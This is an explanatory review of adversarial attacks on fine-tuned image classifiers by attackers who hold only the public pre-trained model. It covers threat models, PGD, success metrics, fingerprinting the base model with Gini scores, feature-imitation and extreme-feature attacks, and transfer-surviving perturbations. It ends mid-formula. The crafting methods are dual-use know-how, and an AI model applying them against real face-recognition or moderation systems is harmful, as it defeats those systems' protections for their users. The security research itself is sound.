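# Attackers who have only the public pre-trained model, and three-step adversarial training as a defence against them

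## What does an attacker know who has only the public pre-trained model?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as a species of bird or a person's name. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers that each combine the numbers they receive according to adjustable weights and pass the results on. Training sets these weights. Because training from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, developers often start with a network that somebody else has trained and published, and adapt it to their own task. They usually keep the adapted model private, but anyone can still download the original network, including an attacker who wants to make the private model fail.

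### Adversarial examples

The failures come from adversarial examples, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines as inputs whose classification an attacker can change, often with only a minimal alteration. A person still recognises what the altered picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) reproduces the best-known case, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too faint to see.

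Two research groups found around 2013 that they could compute such changes with gradients. A gradient lists, for every pixel, how much the network's error would rise or fall if that pixel were slightly brighter. Computing it exactly requires the network's weights, but keeping the weights private is not enough to protect a model, because an adversarial example built to fool one network often fools another, even one with a different architecture. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the input on a model they hold, the surrogate, and submits it to the model they want to fool, the target.

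### Pre-training and the ways to reuse a model

Pre-training is the first round of training, which uses a large general dataset and takes a lot of computation. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, give the example of Google's InceptionV3, a 48-layer network that took two weeks to train on eight processors with about 1.28 million labelled images. To show the benefit of starting from a pre-trained model, they trained a network to tell 65 faces apart using ten pictures of each. The network reached 93.47% accuracy when they started from a public face-recognition model, but the same architecture did little better than guessing when they started from random weights.

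The developer copies every layer of the public model except the last, which produced labels for the old task, and adds a new last layer for the new classes. The copied layers are called the backbone, and the numbers they output for a picture are that picture's features. Wang and colleagues sort reuse methods by how many of the copied layers the developer freezes, or leaves unchanged, during the new training.

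A developer who freezes the whole backbone trains only the new layer, which gives a linear classifier on fixed features. This takes little compute and works best when the new task resembles the old one. A developer can also freeze only the first several layers and train the later ones, or use full fine-tuning, which starts from the published weights and updates all of them. For large models, developers also use methods such as LoRA and adapters, which freeze the published weights and train small added modules.

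Whether a linear classifier or full fine-tuning is more accurate depends on the task. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) adapted ResNet-18, a small, widely used image network pre-trained on the ImageNet photo collection. On a set of 200 bird species, the linear classifier reached 67.02% accuracy and full fine-tuning reached 77.67%. On dog breeds, the linear classifier was slightly more accurate, at 84.22% against 81.84%, probably because the dog pictures are a subset of ImageNet and the published features already suited them. Training from random weights gave 69.76% on birds and 70.77% on dogs.

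How the developer adapts the public model also determines how much of the private model an attacker already has. If the developer trained only a linear classifier on top of the backbone, an attacker who has downloaded the backbone has every weight except those in the last layer. If the developer froze only the early layers, the attacker has the exact weights for those layers and the pre-trained weights for the rest. If the developer fine-tuned the whole model, the attacker knows the starting values of nearly all the weights but none of their final values.

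### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker knows, can do and wants. Chin and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights and architecture of the pre-trained model but no access to the model that the developer made from it. Usually the attacker also lacks the developer's training data and labels. We can call this a "pre-trained-only attacker".

The attacker can alter an input and submit it. A perturbation budget limits the alteration, most often by capping the change to any single pixel (the L-infinity norm). Budgets differ a lot between papers, so a success rate means little without the budget used. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) allows each pixel to change by up to 10 of the 255 brightness levels, or about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chin and colleagues report a budget of 0.4 on the same scale, which is about ten times as large,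 and a change of that size may be obvious.

The attacker wants the target model to give a wrong label. Any wrong label will do in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as the identity of an authorised user. Most work on this threat model has studied untargeted attacks. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) study the harder, targeted version in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. Their attacker picks a "threat image" and succeeds only if the target model gives the altered input the same label as that image.

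The pre-trained-only attacker does not search by trial and error on the target, and Wang and colleagues expect theirs to submit a single input. A query-based attacker submits many inputs, reads the labels or confidence scores, and uses them to improve the next attempt. According to NIST, recent query methods typically need under 1,000 queries. Older and broader estimates are much higher. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, mention hundreds to millions.

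At the other extreme, the white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including, by NIST's definition, the training data. NIST notes that this strong assumption is meant to test a system against the worst case.

| | Pre-trained-only attacker | White-box attacker | Query-based attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public pre-trained weights and architecture | Known | Known, but not needed | Not needed |
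| Weights of the fine-tuned target | Hidden | Known | Hidden |
| Developer's training data and labels | Usually hidden | Known | Hidden |
| Which layers the developer froze | Differs between papers | Known | Hidden |
| Target's answers while building the input | None | Unlimited, on a private copy | Labels or scores, often for hundreds of inputs or more |
| Source of gradients | The public model | The target itself | Estimates from the answers, or none |

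The papers in the first column make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which layers the developer froze, because official tutorials often reveal this, but they later drop the assumption. Their attacker also has at least one picture from the class the attacker wants to imitate. For untargeted attacks, a set of five pictures from different classes was often enough. Rezaei and Liu assume that the attacker knows the layers the developer copied from the public model, but not the newly trained layers on top of them, and has no class names, samples from any class or confidence scores. They had authentication in mind, where an attacker with a sample of the victim's face or voice could simply present it. Their attacker does query the target, submitting several crafted inputs in turn until one is accepted, but never uses the target's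 answers to craft them.

The attacker in Zheng and colleagues' work falls in between. This attacker has the particular test picture they want the target to misread, but knows neither the fine-tuned weights nor how the developer fine-tuned the model. The same must be true of the attacker in Chin and colleagues' experiments, since the attack perturbs each test picture individually, though it never uses the picture's label.

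An attack can work much better when the attacker has pictures like those the target classifies. Lei and colleagues trained a perturbation generator on one dataset and used it to attack classifiers for another, across ten publicly available encoders (backbones trained without a fixed labelling task). When the target classified animal photographs and the attacker had trained on those same photographs, an average of 97.74% of the altered inputs received the label the attacker wanted. The average fell to 60.83% when the attacker had only CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of objects and animals. All ten encoders were small networks pre-trained on CIFAR-10, so the size of the gap may differ for larger networks.

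Papers also differ on how much the attacker knows about the public model. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024), some attackers know the model fully and others only partially, but none knows the downstream task, meaning the developer's own task. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) list five things an attacker might know: the dataset, final weights, backbone, mode of tuning, and depth of tuning. An attacker who knows all five is "white-box", and one who knows none is "black-box". Those in between are "grey-box" and know at least the backbone. Zheng and colleagues classify attacks by much the same attacker as black-box transfer attacks, so what the attacker knows matters more than the label.

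In both *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) and the 2024 paper on secure fine-tuning, the defender controls the fine-tuning and can change the structure of the downstream model. In the 2024 paper, the defender also had no part in the pre-training and has limited computing resources. Such a developer could not use a defence that requires pre-training a new ImageNet model.

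### How the attacker computes the input

The standard tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label and θ is the weights of the network. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction for each pixel, +1 or −1. The step size α sets how far each pixel moves. The projection Π returns any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Implementations also clip pixels to the range an image file can hold. PGD-k means k such steps. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step as large as the whole budget.

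Suppose a pixel has brightness 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the attack has a budget of 8 and a step size of 4. The pixel may end anywhere from 112 to 128. PGD commonly begins at a random point within the budget. In this example, the random start adds 3, so the pixel begins at 123. The gradients below are invented for illustration.

| Step | Pixel before | Gradient | After moving by 4 | After projection |
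| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 123 | +0.02 | 127 | 127 |
| 2 | 127 | +0.70 | 131 | 128 |
| 3 | 128 | −0.10 | 124 | 124 |

The second gradient is 35 times the first, but the step is 4 both times. The projection then cuts the second step short at 128. The direction reverses in the third step, which can happen because the other pixels have all changed too and brightening this one no longer helps. The final change is +4, half the budget.

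Step size and number of steps together limit how far the attack can move a pixel. Three steps of size 1 could not move this pixel from 120 to the edge of its range. Chin and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.4, so a pixel that moves in the same direction at every step ends exactly at the limit.

The random start guards against an unlucky starting point. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The runs ended at many different altered pictures, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This is part of why researchers treat PGD as a serious test of a model, and why Mądry and colleagues also used it in adversarial training, a defence that trains the network on the inputs PGD produces.

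An attacker with only the pre-trained model cannot use the formula as it stands, because θ belongs to the hidden target and y is a label from a task they may know nothing about. They replace θ with the public model's weights. As *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) points out, a pre-trained encoder outputs only a feature vector, so attacks that need a predicted label do not apply to it directly. The attacker therefore uses a loss on the features.

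### How researchers score an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly. Chin and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of those correctly classified inputs that the model gets wrong under attack. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attacker alters them.

The three fit together. An input counts towards accuracy under attack if the model classified it correctly to begin with and the attack then failed on it. The first has probability equal to the clean accuracy, and given the first, the second has probability 1 − ASR. So

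accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR)

Chin and colleagues' fine-tuned bird classifier had a clean accuracy of 77.67% and an ASR of 50.33%. Out of 10,000 pictures it would get 7,767 right; the attack would overturn about 3,909 of those and leave 3,858, an accuracy under attack of 38.6%. For the linear classifier on the same birds, with 67.02% and 96.47%, the product is 2.4%. (The equality leaves out pictures that the model got wrong when clean and that happen to come right under attack. A study that counts those will report a slightly higher accuracy.)

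ASR alone can mislead, because a poor classifier has fewer correct answers for an attack to change. On photographs of human actions, the network that Chin and colleagues trained from random weights had an ASR of 5.82%, lower than the 7.16% for Renofeation, the defence they propose. But Renofeation was more accurate under attack, at 73.4% compared with 48.9%, because its clean accuracy was 79.07% and the other network's was 51.90%.

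Other papers define success differently. Arakelyan and colleagues divide the number of misclassified pictures by the number of all test pictures, including those the model misclassified before the attack. Under that definition, the fine-tuned bird classifier would show a success rate of about 61% instead of 50%, and an attack that changed nothing would score 22%. Lei and colleagues report accuracy under attack together with a targeted fooling rate, the share of altered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. In several of their tests on CIFAR-10, the fooling rate is 100% while the accuracy stays at 10.21%. This is because CIFAR-10 has ten classes of roughly equal size, so about a tenth of the pictures already belonged to the chosen class and still count as correct.

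## Why does this attacker matter in practice?

Chin and colleagues argue that protecting models from this attacker is crucial because fine-tuning is so popular. They point to Google's Cloud AutoML and Microsoft's Custom Vision, commercial services whose customers upload their own data to fine-tune a pre-trained model. They give no figures for how many people use either service or how common fine-tuning is.

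The popularity of public models makes the attack a practical danger only if the attacker can work out which model a particular target is built on, and if the attack needs few enough resources, or works well enough, to be worth using instead of something simpler.

### How many models come from a public base?

The best public figures come from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that it grew to more than 2 million public models during 2025. The 200 most popular, or 0.01% of the total, accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, while about half of the models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

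Many of these models descend from one another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on the site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 language model, which has 146 descendants. The tree spans five generations because developers fine-tuned models that others had already fine-tuned.

The "derivatives" in these counts include more than fine-tuned models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived if it was made from another model's weights by further training, quantization or merging. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to save memory, and merging combines the weights of several models. In the Granite tree, only five of the base model's eighteen direct children are fine-tuned, and the other thirteen are quantized copies.

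Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the family with the most derivatives. Constellation Research quotes a count of 151,448 from a second Hugging Face report, published in August 2026. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, gives Alibaba's own figure, which is about twice as high.

| Who counted | When | Qwen derivatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face, derivative models | March 2026 | More than 113,000 |
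| Hugging Face, every model tagged "Qwen" | March 2026 | More than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, quoted by Rai | August 2026 | More than 300,000 |

Even on Hugging Face's lower August count, Qwen is well ahead of Google, with 82,506 derivatives, and has 2.6 times as many as Meta. Many derivatives may be experiments that nobody uses, so Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* counts only those with more than five downloads. By that count too, a growing share of fine-tuned models during 2025 were built on base models from five organisations.

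But the attacker needs a particular set of weights, and a family can contain many base models. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to Rai. Dividing Hugging Face's August count evenly among 460 models gives about 330 derivatives each, though the real distribution is probably very uneven. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) describes about 1,500 mainline open language models as the foundation of the wider ecosystem, which is far fewer than 2 million but many more than five.

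These counts are only indirect evidence about the pre-trained-only attacker. Most of the models counted are for text, whereas Chin and colleagues attacked image classifiers. More importantly, every derivative on a public hub is public, so an attacker can download it and attack it directly. The pre-trained-only attacker matters for derivatives that developers keep private, which the hub counts can't include.

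The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, perhaps for content moderation, so some people have a reason to fool it. A website that runs the public version unchanged is open to a white-box attack, while one that first fine-tunes it privately faces an attacker who has only the pre-trained model.

How much of the model developers retrain also matters, because the attacker knows any weights they leave unchanged. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model*, write that developers usually update all the weights of small models, but that updating only some is more practical for large ones. Most downloads are of fairly small models. Hugging Face reports that the median download in 2025 had 406 million weights, although the mean was 20.8 billion. Small models take less compute to fine-tune fully, but a developer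 may not have enough data to do it well. Wang and colleagues trained a face classifier on 50 pictures per person. It reached 97.69% accuracy with the whole backbone frozen, but only 19.1% when they retrained two more layers. So developers with less data may have to leave more of the weights unchanged.

### Can the attacker find out which base a model came from?

Developers on Hugging Face often name the base model they fine-tuned. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from a tag in each model's description that links a fine-tuned model to its parent. The developer of a private model doesn't need to publish such a tag, so the attacker has to guess the base model or test for it.

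In 2018 guessing was fairly easy for image models, because each of the services and software libraries that Wang and colleagues studied offered only a handful of base models. Google also advertised customers who had deployed models built with its service, which could have helped attackers find targets. For cases where guessing is not enough, Wang and colleagues developed a test that works when the developer has frozen the backbone and trained only the last layer. The scores that such a model gives its classes are

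S(x) = W · T(x) + b

Here T(x) is the list of features that the backbone computes for the picture x, W is the weights of the last layer, and b is a list of biases, which are fixed numbers that the last layer adds to the class scores, one for each class. If the attacker finds a picture whose features are all zero, the first term is zero and the scores are just the biases, which are nearly equal. A picture that gives zero features in one public model generally does not do so in another.

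The test has five steps:

1. Collect the public models that the developer might have used.
2. For each candidate, adjust the pixels of a picture until the candidate's features are as close to zero as possible. Wang and colleagues made ten such "fingerprint" pictures per candidate.
3. Submit the pictures to the target and record the score of every class.
4. Measure how unequal the scores are with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. It is 0 when all the scores are equal and approaches 1 when one class has nearly everything.
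5. Pick the candidate with the lowest average, provided it is below about 0.1.

Suppose a three-class model has biases of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09 (invented numbers). A fingerprint for the right base gives scores close to these biases, while an ordinary photograph might give 7.2, 0.4 and −1.5.

Wang and colleagues tried this on seven classifiers, each built on a different public model. The average coefficient was at most 0.058 for the right candidate and at least 0.443 for a wrong one. The test could also distinguish two versions of InceptionV3 that Google had released at different times and that differed only in their weights. Using ten pictures for each of seven candidates takes 70 queries, whereas a query-based attack usually needs hundreds or more.

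The test needs the score of every class, so it would not work in this form on a service that returns only the winning label. It also fails when the developer has retrained the backbone, because a picture that gives zero features in the public model no longer does so in the target. On a traffic-sign classifier with some retrained layers and a flower classifier with full fine-tuning, the coefficient always stayed above 0.839. Developers can also hide the base on purpose by retraining the classifier to push its features away from those of the public model. When Wang and colleagues did this to two of their classifiers, the coefficient for the correct base rose above 0.98.

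A failed test is still useful to an attacker, because it means either that the base model is not among the candidates or that the developer retrained more than the last layer. Wang and colleagues expect their attack to work less well in both cases, so an attacker who doesn't care which service they fool could test several and attack only the ones that match.

Wang and colleagues also built classifiers by following the tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's CNTK and Facebook's PyTorch. For each classifier with a frozen backbone, they identified the public model it was built on, then altered pictures so that the public model's features for them resembled those of other pictures. The alterations were no larger, on the same measure of visible distortion, than ones they had found undetectable by eye on faces.

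| Tutorial | Base model | What the researchers trained | Gini coefficient for the correct base | Targeted attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | Last layer only (the default) | 0.061 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | VGG16 | Last layer only (not the default) | 0.0045 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet-18 | Last layer only | 0.004 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | ResNet-18 | All layers | Not reported | 87.4% |

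The services were somewhat less exposed than the table suggests. CNTK's tutorial recommended full fine-tuning of ResNet-18, so the 99.4% does not apply to a user who kept the default settings. The PyTorch task had only two classes, ants and bees, so any mistake counts as a targeted success. The researchers trained the Google classifier with the same procedure, but on their own machine rather than in Google's cloud.

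The last row is the most worrying for developers who rely on fine-tuning to protect them. Wang and colleagues attributed the high success rate to brief training at a low learning rate, which had hardly changed the weights. A developer can fine-tune every layer and still have a model very close to the public one. However, these tutorials were from 2018, so we can infer little from the results about what the same companies offer today.

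More recent work on tracing a model's origin deals largely with language models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) studies descendants of Llama and Qwen models, as well as ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 image networks. To capture the language models' knowledge, it uses 50 prompts from each of six datasets and collects five answers to each prompt, or 1,500 answers per model. This is far more than 70 queries, but an attacker could easily send that many to a service with no strict limit on use.

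Other set-ups are further from the attacker's situation. One test in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) gives ten candidate ancestors for a fine-tuned model: its parent, its grandparent and eight unrelated models. An attacker who started from all 1,500 or so mainline language models would face a much harder search. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that the collection contains every model in the family tree. An attacker with only the public pre-trained model lacks at least the target, and perhaps also private models between the target and its public ancestor.

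### What does the attack cost, and how many models can it reach?

An attacker who knows the base model needs little computation. Wang and colleagues needed about two minutes on one graphics card, using 2,000 optimisation steps, to alter one picture so that it imitated another. At that rate, a thousand pictures would take about 33 hours. Chin and colleagues' attack uses only 40 steps per picture. Neither attack requires the attacker to train a surrogate, because the published base model already serves as one.

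The attacker can also use the same altered picture against several targets without further computation, because making it never involves the target. Suppose several developers have frozen the same backbone, and an attacker alters a photograph of a cat until its features exactly match those of a photograph of a dog. Each developer's model will then give the altered cat the same label as the dog. That label will vary between models, since one may sort animals by species and another by whether they belong indoors, and some models may give cats and dogs the same label anyway. A reusable picture is therefore more of a threat if the attacker wants any mistake than if they want a particular one.

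Fine-tuning weakens this effect but does not remove it. On the bird photographs, Chin and colleagues' attack succeeded about half as often against ordinary fine-tuning as against the linear classifier. They also tested two variants of fine-tuning that keep the new model close to the old one. The attack succeeded 50.08% of the time against L2SP, which penalises changes to the weights, and 58.83% of the time against DELTA, which penalises changes to the features. The L2SP rate is almost the same as the rate for ordinary fine-tuning. An attacker could have sent the same altered photographs to all four models, but the separate rates don't measure how many would have fooled every model. The four models were also trained on the same bird photographs, which models from unrelated developers would not be.

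Wang and colleagues compare a popular base model to a popular software library, where a single flaw exposes every program that uses it. The comparison is useful but imperfect. Programs often run identical copies of a library, whereas fine-tuning changes each copy of a model, so the flaw may not survive in all of them. However, a flaw in a base model is harder to fix, because developers who switch to a corrected model have to repeat their own training, whereas they can simply install a corrected library.

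The family trees do not establish how far related models share weaknesses. Laufer and colleagues found that models in the same family resemble one another more than randomly chosen models do, but they compared the models' descriptions and documentation, and models with similar descriptions can make different mistakes.

### Would a real attacker use it?

All of this shows only that an attacker would have the opportunity. Wang and colleagues did not attack any customer's model, for ethical reasons, and they shared their findings with researchers at Google, Microsoft and Facebook before publishing. Chin and colleagues attacked models they had trained themselves on research datasets. Neither paper documents such an attack against a working service or estimates how often one might happen.

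Many deployed models may be built on private base models, which is one reason to expect few cases of this attack. Yang and colleagues list GPT-4, Claude and PaLM among the closed models, whose weights an attacker cannot download. Chin and colleagues give AutoML and Custom Vision as examples, but don't show that either starts from a public model. Wang and colleagues answer that an attacker could pose as a customer to obtain a private base. That works if the company gives its customers the weights, but a company that fine-tunes models on its own servers doesn't need to. The attacker would then have to use a public model as the surrogate, and would lose the advantage of knowing the target's starting weights.

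Some evidence suggests that companies build on public models. Hugging Face says that startups frequently use open models as default components, and that over 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts on its site. However, Hugging Face has an interest in saying so, and having an account does not show what a company has deployed.

Attackers may also have easier options, such as showing a face-recognition system a photograph of an authorised user. The gradient-based attack assumes the attacker can edit the exact pixels the model receives. This is realistic for a website that accepts uploads, but much less so for a door lock with its own camera.

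Random damage may be enough to fool a fragile model. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people by their irises, and their untargeted attack fooled it nearly every time, even when they computed the attack on the wrong layer of the public model. They concluded that the classifier was reacting to the alterations as if they were noise. When they randomly dropped 2% of the pixels from unaltered pictures, the classifier's accuracy fell from 88.27% to 51.93%. An attacker who only wanted that classifier to make mistakes would not have needed gradients or to know which public model it came from.

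## How can an input built on the pre-trained model fool a model fine-tuned from it?

The public model has its own class labels, such as ImageNet's categories. An attacker who doesn't know the target's labels could use these to make an input that fools the public model, and hope that it fools the target too.

Wang and colleagues ran a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner on the public model, but fewer than 0.3% of the resulting pictures fooled the classifiers built on that model. They attribute this to the last layer. The attack pushes a picture across a boundary between two of the public model's classes, and the developer discarded that boundary along with the old last layer.

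The fine-tuned model inherits the public backbone, so most attacks under this threat model change the features that the backbone computes. The developer's own layers then turn the changed features into a wrong label.

### Imitating another picture's features

Suppose the developer froze the first K layers. Write T(x) for the output of those layers and G for everything the developer trained on top of them. The target computes S(x) = G(T(x)). If the attacker can alter a picture into x′ so that T(x′) equals T(xₜ), where xₜ is some other picture, then

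S(x′) = G(T(x′)) = G(T(xₜ)) = S(xₜ)

The target must give both pictures the same label, whatever G is, because the later layers receive only the output of layer K. Wang and colleagues point out that the same principle applies to networks with shortcuts that skip layers, such as ResNets, because each block of layers takes its input only from the block before.

An exact match is rarely possible with a small alteration, so Wang and colleagues make the mismatch as small as they can:

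minimise ‖T(x′) − T(xₜ)‖₂ subject to d(x′, x) < P

Here x is the original picture, P is the budget, and d is DSSIM, a measure of visible distortion that is 0 for identical pictures. For an untargeted attack, attackers try pictures from several classes and use the one whose features they can match most closely.

If the developer trained only a linear last layer, we can work out how close the match has to be. Let e be the remaining mismatch in the features, and let m be the margin by which the score of xₜ's class, a, beats that of a rival class, b. The mismatch changes that margin by (wₐ − w_b)·e, where wₐ and w_b are the two classes' weights. The altered picture is therefore certain to get xₜ's label if

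‖e‖₂ < m / ‖wₐ − w_b‖₂

for every rival b. The attacker can't check this condition without the weights, but making e smaller always helps to meet it.

For example, suppose a backbone has only two features, h₁ and h₂, and a developer has trained a linear layer to tell wrens from gulls (all the numbers are invented):

wren score = 1.0 h₁ + 0.2 h₂

gull score = 0.3 h₁ + 0.9 h₂

The difference is 0.7 (h₁ − h₂), so the classifier outputs "wren" whenever h₁ is larger than h₂. The attacker can compute both features but does not know the four weights.

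| Picture | h₁, h₂ | Wren score | Gull score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a gull | 2, 10 | 4.0 | 9.6 | Gull |
| Photograph of a wren | 8, 1 | 8.2 | 3.3 | Wren |
| Gull altered to imitate the wren | 7, 2 | 7.4 | 3.9 | Wren |
| Gull altered to make h₁ very large | 50, 0 | 50.0 | 15.0 | Wren |
| The imitation, after the developer fine-tunes the backbone | 4, 6 | 5.2 | 6.6 | Gull |

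The imitation misses the wren's features by 1 in each direction and still gets the wren's label. In the last row, the pixels are the same as in the imitation, but fine-tuning has changed how the backbone computes features from them, and the attack fails. (The example keeps the last layer unchanged to isolate this effect.)

The proof fails at the same point. Once the developer updates every weight, the backbone computes T′ instead of T. Write Δ(x) = T′(x) − T(x) for the change that fine-tuning makes to a picture's features. Then

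T′(x′) − T′(xₜ) = [T(x′) − T(xₜ)] + [Δ(x′) − Δ(xₜ)]

The attacker can shrink the first bracket but can't control the second. If fine-tuning shifted the features of both pictures by the same amount, the second bracket would be zero and the attack would work as before. This isn't guaranteed, because the developer's training determines Δ for ordinary photographs, while x′ is an odd picture that the attacker has optimised against T. Only experiments can therefore show whether the attack still works after full fine-tuning.

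Wang and colleagues attacked four classifiers, each trained with the reuse method that gave the best accuracy for its task:

| Task | Layers frozen | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack succeeds less often as the developer retrains more layers, but the tasks, networks and budgets also differ, so the table can't show how much of the fall is due to retraining. A better test is to attack one classifier at different depths. On traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen one. Past layer 10, the public model's features no longer match the target's. Attacks aimed at earlier layers also work badly, because those layers respond to lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly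 changing the picture. On faces, targeted success was above 88.4% when the attack aimed at layer 13 or deeper, but 1.2% at layer 10.

### Driving one feature to an extreme value

Rezaei and Liu's attack doesn't use the target picture. It makes one feature in the penultimate layer, the layer just before the final scores, very large and keeps the others at or below zero, as in the example picture with features 50 and 0. When one feature dominates, the model picks the class with the largest weight on it. The attacker can't predict which class that will be, but someone trying to get past a face check may not care which person they are identified as.

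To build an input x for feature i, Rezaei and Liu minimise

L = γ (Fᵢ(x) − 1000)² + β Σ relu(Fⱼ(x))², summed over all j other than i

Fᵢ(x) is the value of feature i, and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term pulls the chosen feature towards 1,000, and the second pushes down any other feature that is above zero. With γ set to 1 and β to 0.01, the chosen feature has more weight than any of the 4,095 others.

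The classifier's softmax function strengthens the effect. It converts scores into confidences by exponentiating them, so the 35-point lead in the example gives a confidence indistinguishable from 100%, and so rejecting low-confidence answers gives a developer little protection.

Rezaei and Liu tested this on classifiers for 5 to 20 people, built on a frozen public face-recognition model. With five people, the classifier matched 87.82% of the crafted pictures to one of them with over 99% confidence, and with twenty people it matched 79.16%. Ordinary photographs of strangers were matched this confidently 12.60% of the time. An attacker needed about 48 crafted pictures on average to be accepted at least once as each of the five people, and 413 for all twenty. Retraining some of the copied layers made the attack less effective but did not stop it.

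Most of this research barely alters photographs, but Rezaei and Liu set no limit on how much the image can change, often start from a blank image and run 50,000 steps. The attack also depends on feature values that no photograph produces. The largest feature averaged 23.86 for normal faces and never exceeded 47.22, while the attack aimed for 1,000. Rezaei and Liu report that effectiveness fell to 0.27% when they aimed for 200 and to 0.0007% when they aimed for 50.

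Chin and colleagues borrow the idea but keep the change δ to each pixel within their limit of 0.4. They minimise ‖f(x + δ, θ₀) − t‖₂², where θ₀ is the public model's weights, f gives the penultimate features, and t is a list with 1,000 in first place and zeros elsewhere. The first feature need not get anywhere near 1,000, because that number mainly sets the direction of the attack.

### Attacking without the target's classes

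The newly trained last layers of a classifier are often called its head. In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) asked how much weaker an attack is when the attacker doesn't have the head.

In the first experiment, the attacker has labelled pictures from the target's dataset and a surrogate model. The surrogate and the target were both trained on CIFAR-10, with different random seeds. For each class c, the attacker averages the features of its pictures to get a centroid μ_c, then uses the distances ‖f(x + δ) − μ_c‖ as class scores. The attack moves a picture's features away from the centroid of its own class and towards the others. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels out of 255, this cut the target's accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for ordinary PGD, which also used the surrogate's head. The attack therefore needed only the surrogate's features, although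 this attacker knows more than one who has only the pre-trained model.

Their label-blind attack fits the threat model better. It goes back to the public model's own ImageNet classes:

1. Run the picture through the public model and rank the ImageNet classes by score.
2. Choose a class from the ranking.
3. Use PGD to raise that class's probability, staying within the budget.
4. Submit the result to the target.

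The attack relies on features that distinguish ImageNet classes and also matter for the target's task. The picture does not have to belong to any ImageNet class. Choosing a class near the top of the ranking worked better than one lower down.

Abdelkader and colleagues tested the attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a frozen ImageNet backbone, which their paper describes as ResNet-50 in one place and ResNet-18 in another. Using 80 steps and the same budget of 8/255, the attack raised the error rate from 22.10% to 66.19%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised the error rate to 44.38%, so noise alone accounts for about half of the increase.

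This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' failure to transfer a label-based attack. One likely reason is that their attack sought the smallest change that would fool the public model, whereas the label-blind attack keeps altering the input for a fixed number of steps. Abdelkader and colleagues' target was also fragile, as its reaction to random noise shows.

A similar attack did less well against fine-tuned models. In *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020) assume that each class score of the fine-tuned model is roughly a weighted sum of the public model's scores, so their attack changes all of the public scores at once without aiming for a particular class. Across four architectures and three datasets, with a budget of 10/255, it changed the target's answer for 22% to 30% of the pictures. Two standard attacks that raise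 the classification loss changed the answer for 9% to 17%. Without any attack, the fine-tuned models misclassified 8% to 15% of the pictures.

### Attacks designed to survive fine-tuning

Later attackers looked for the parts of a network that fine-tuning changes least. In *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), Ban and Dong compared the weights of several networks before and after fine-tuning and found that the early layers had changed less than the later ones. Early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any task, so they need little adjustment for a new one.

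Their attack, PAP, builds a universal perturbation, a single pattern δ that the attacker adds to every picture. The basic version solves

maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖² over the pre-training pictures, with no pixel of δ above 0.05

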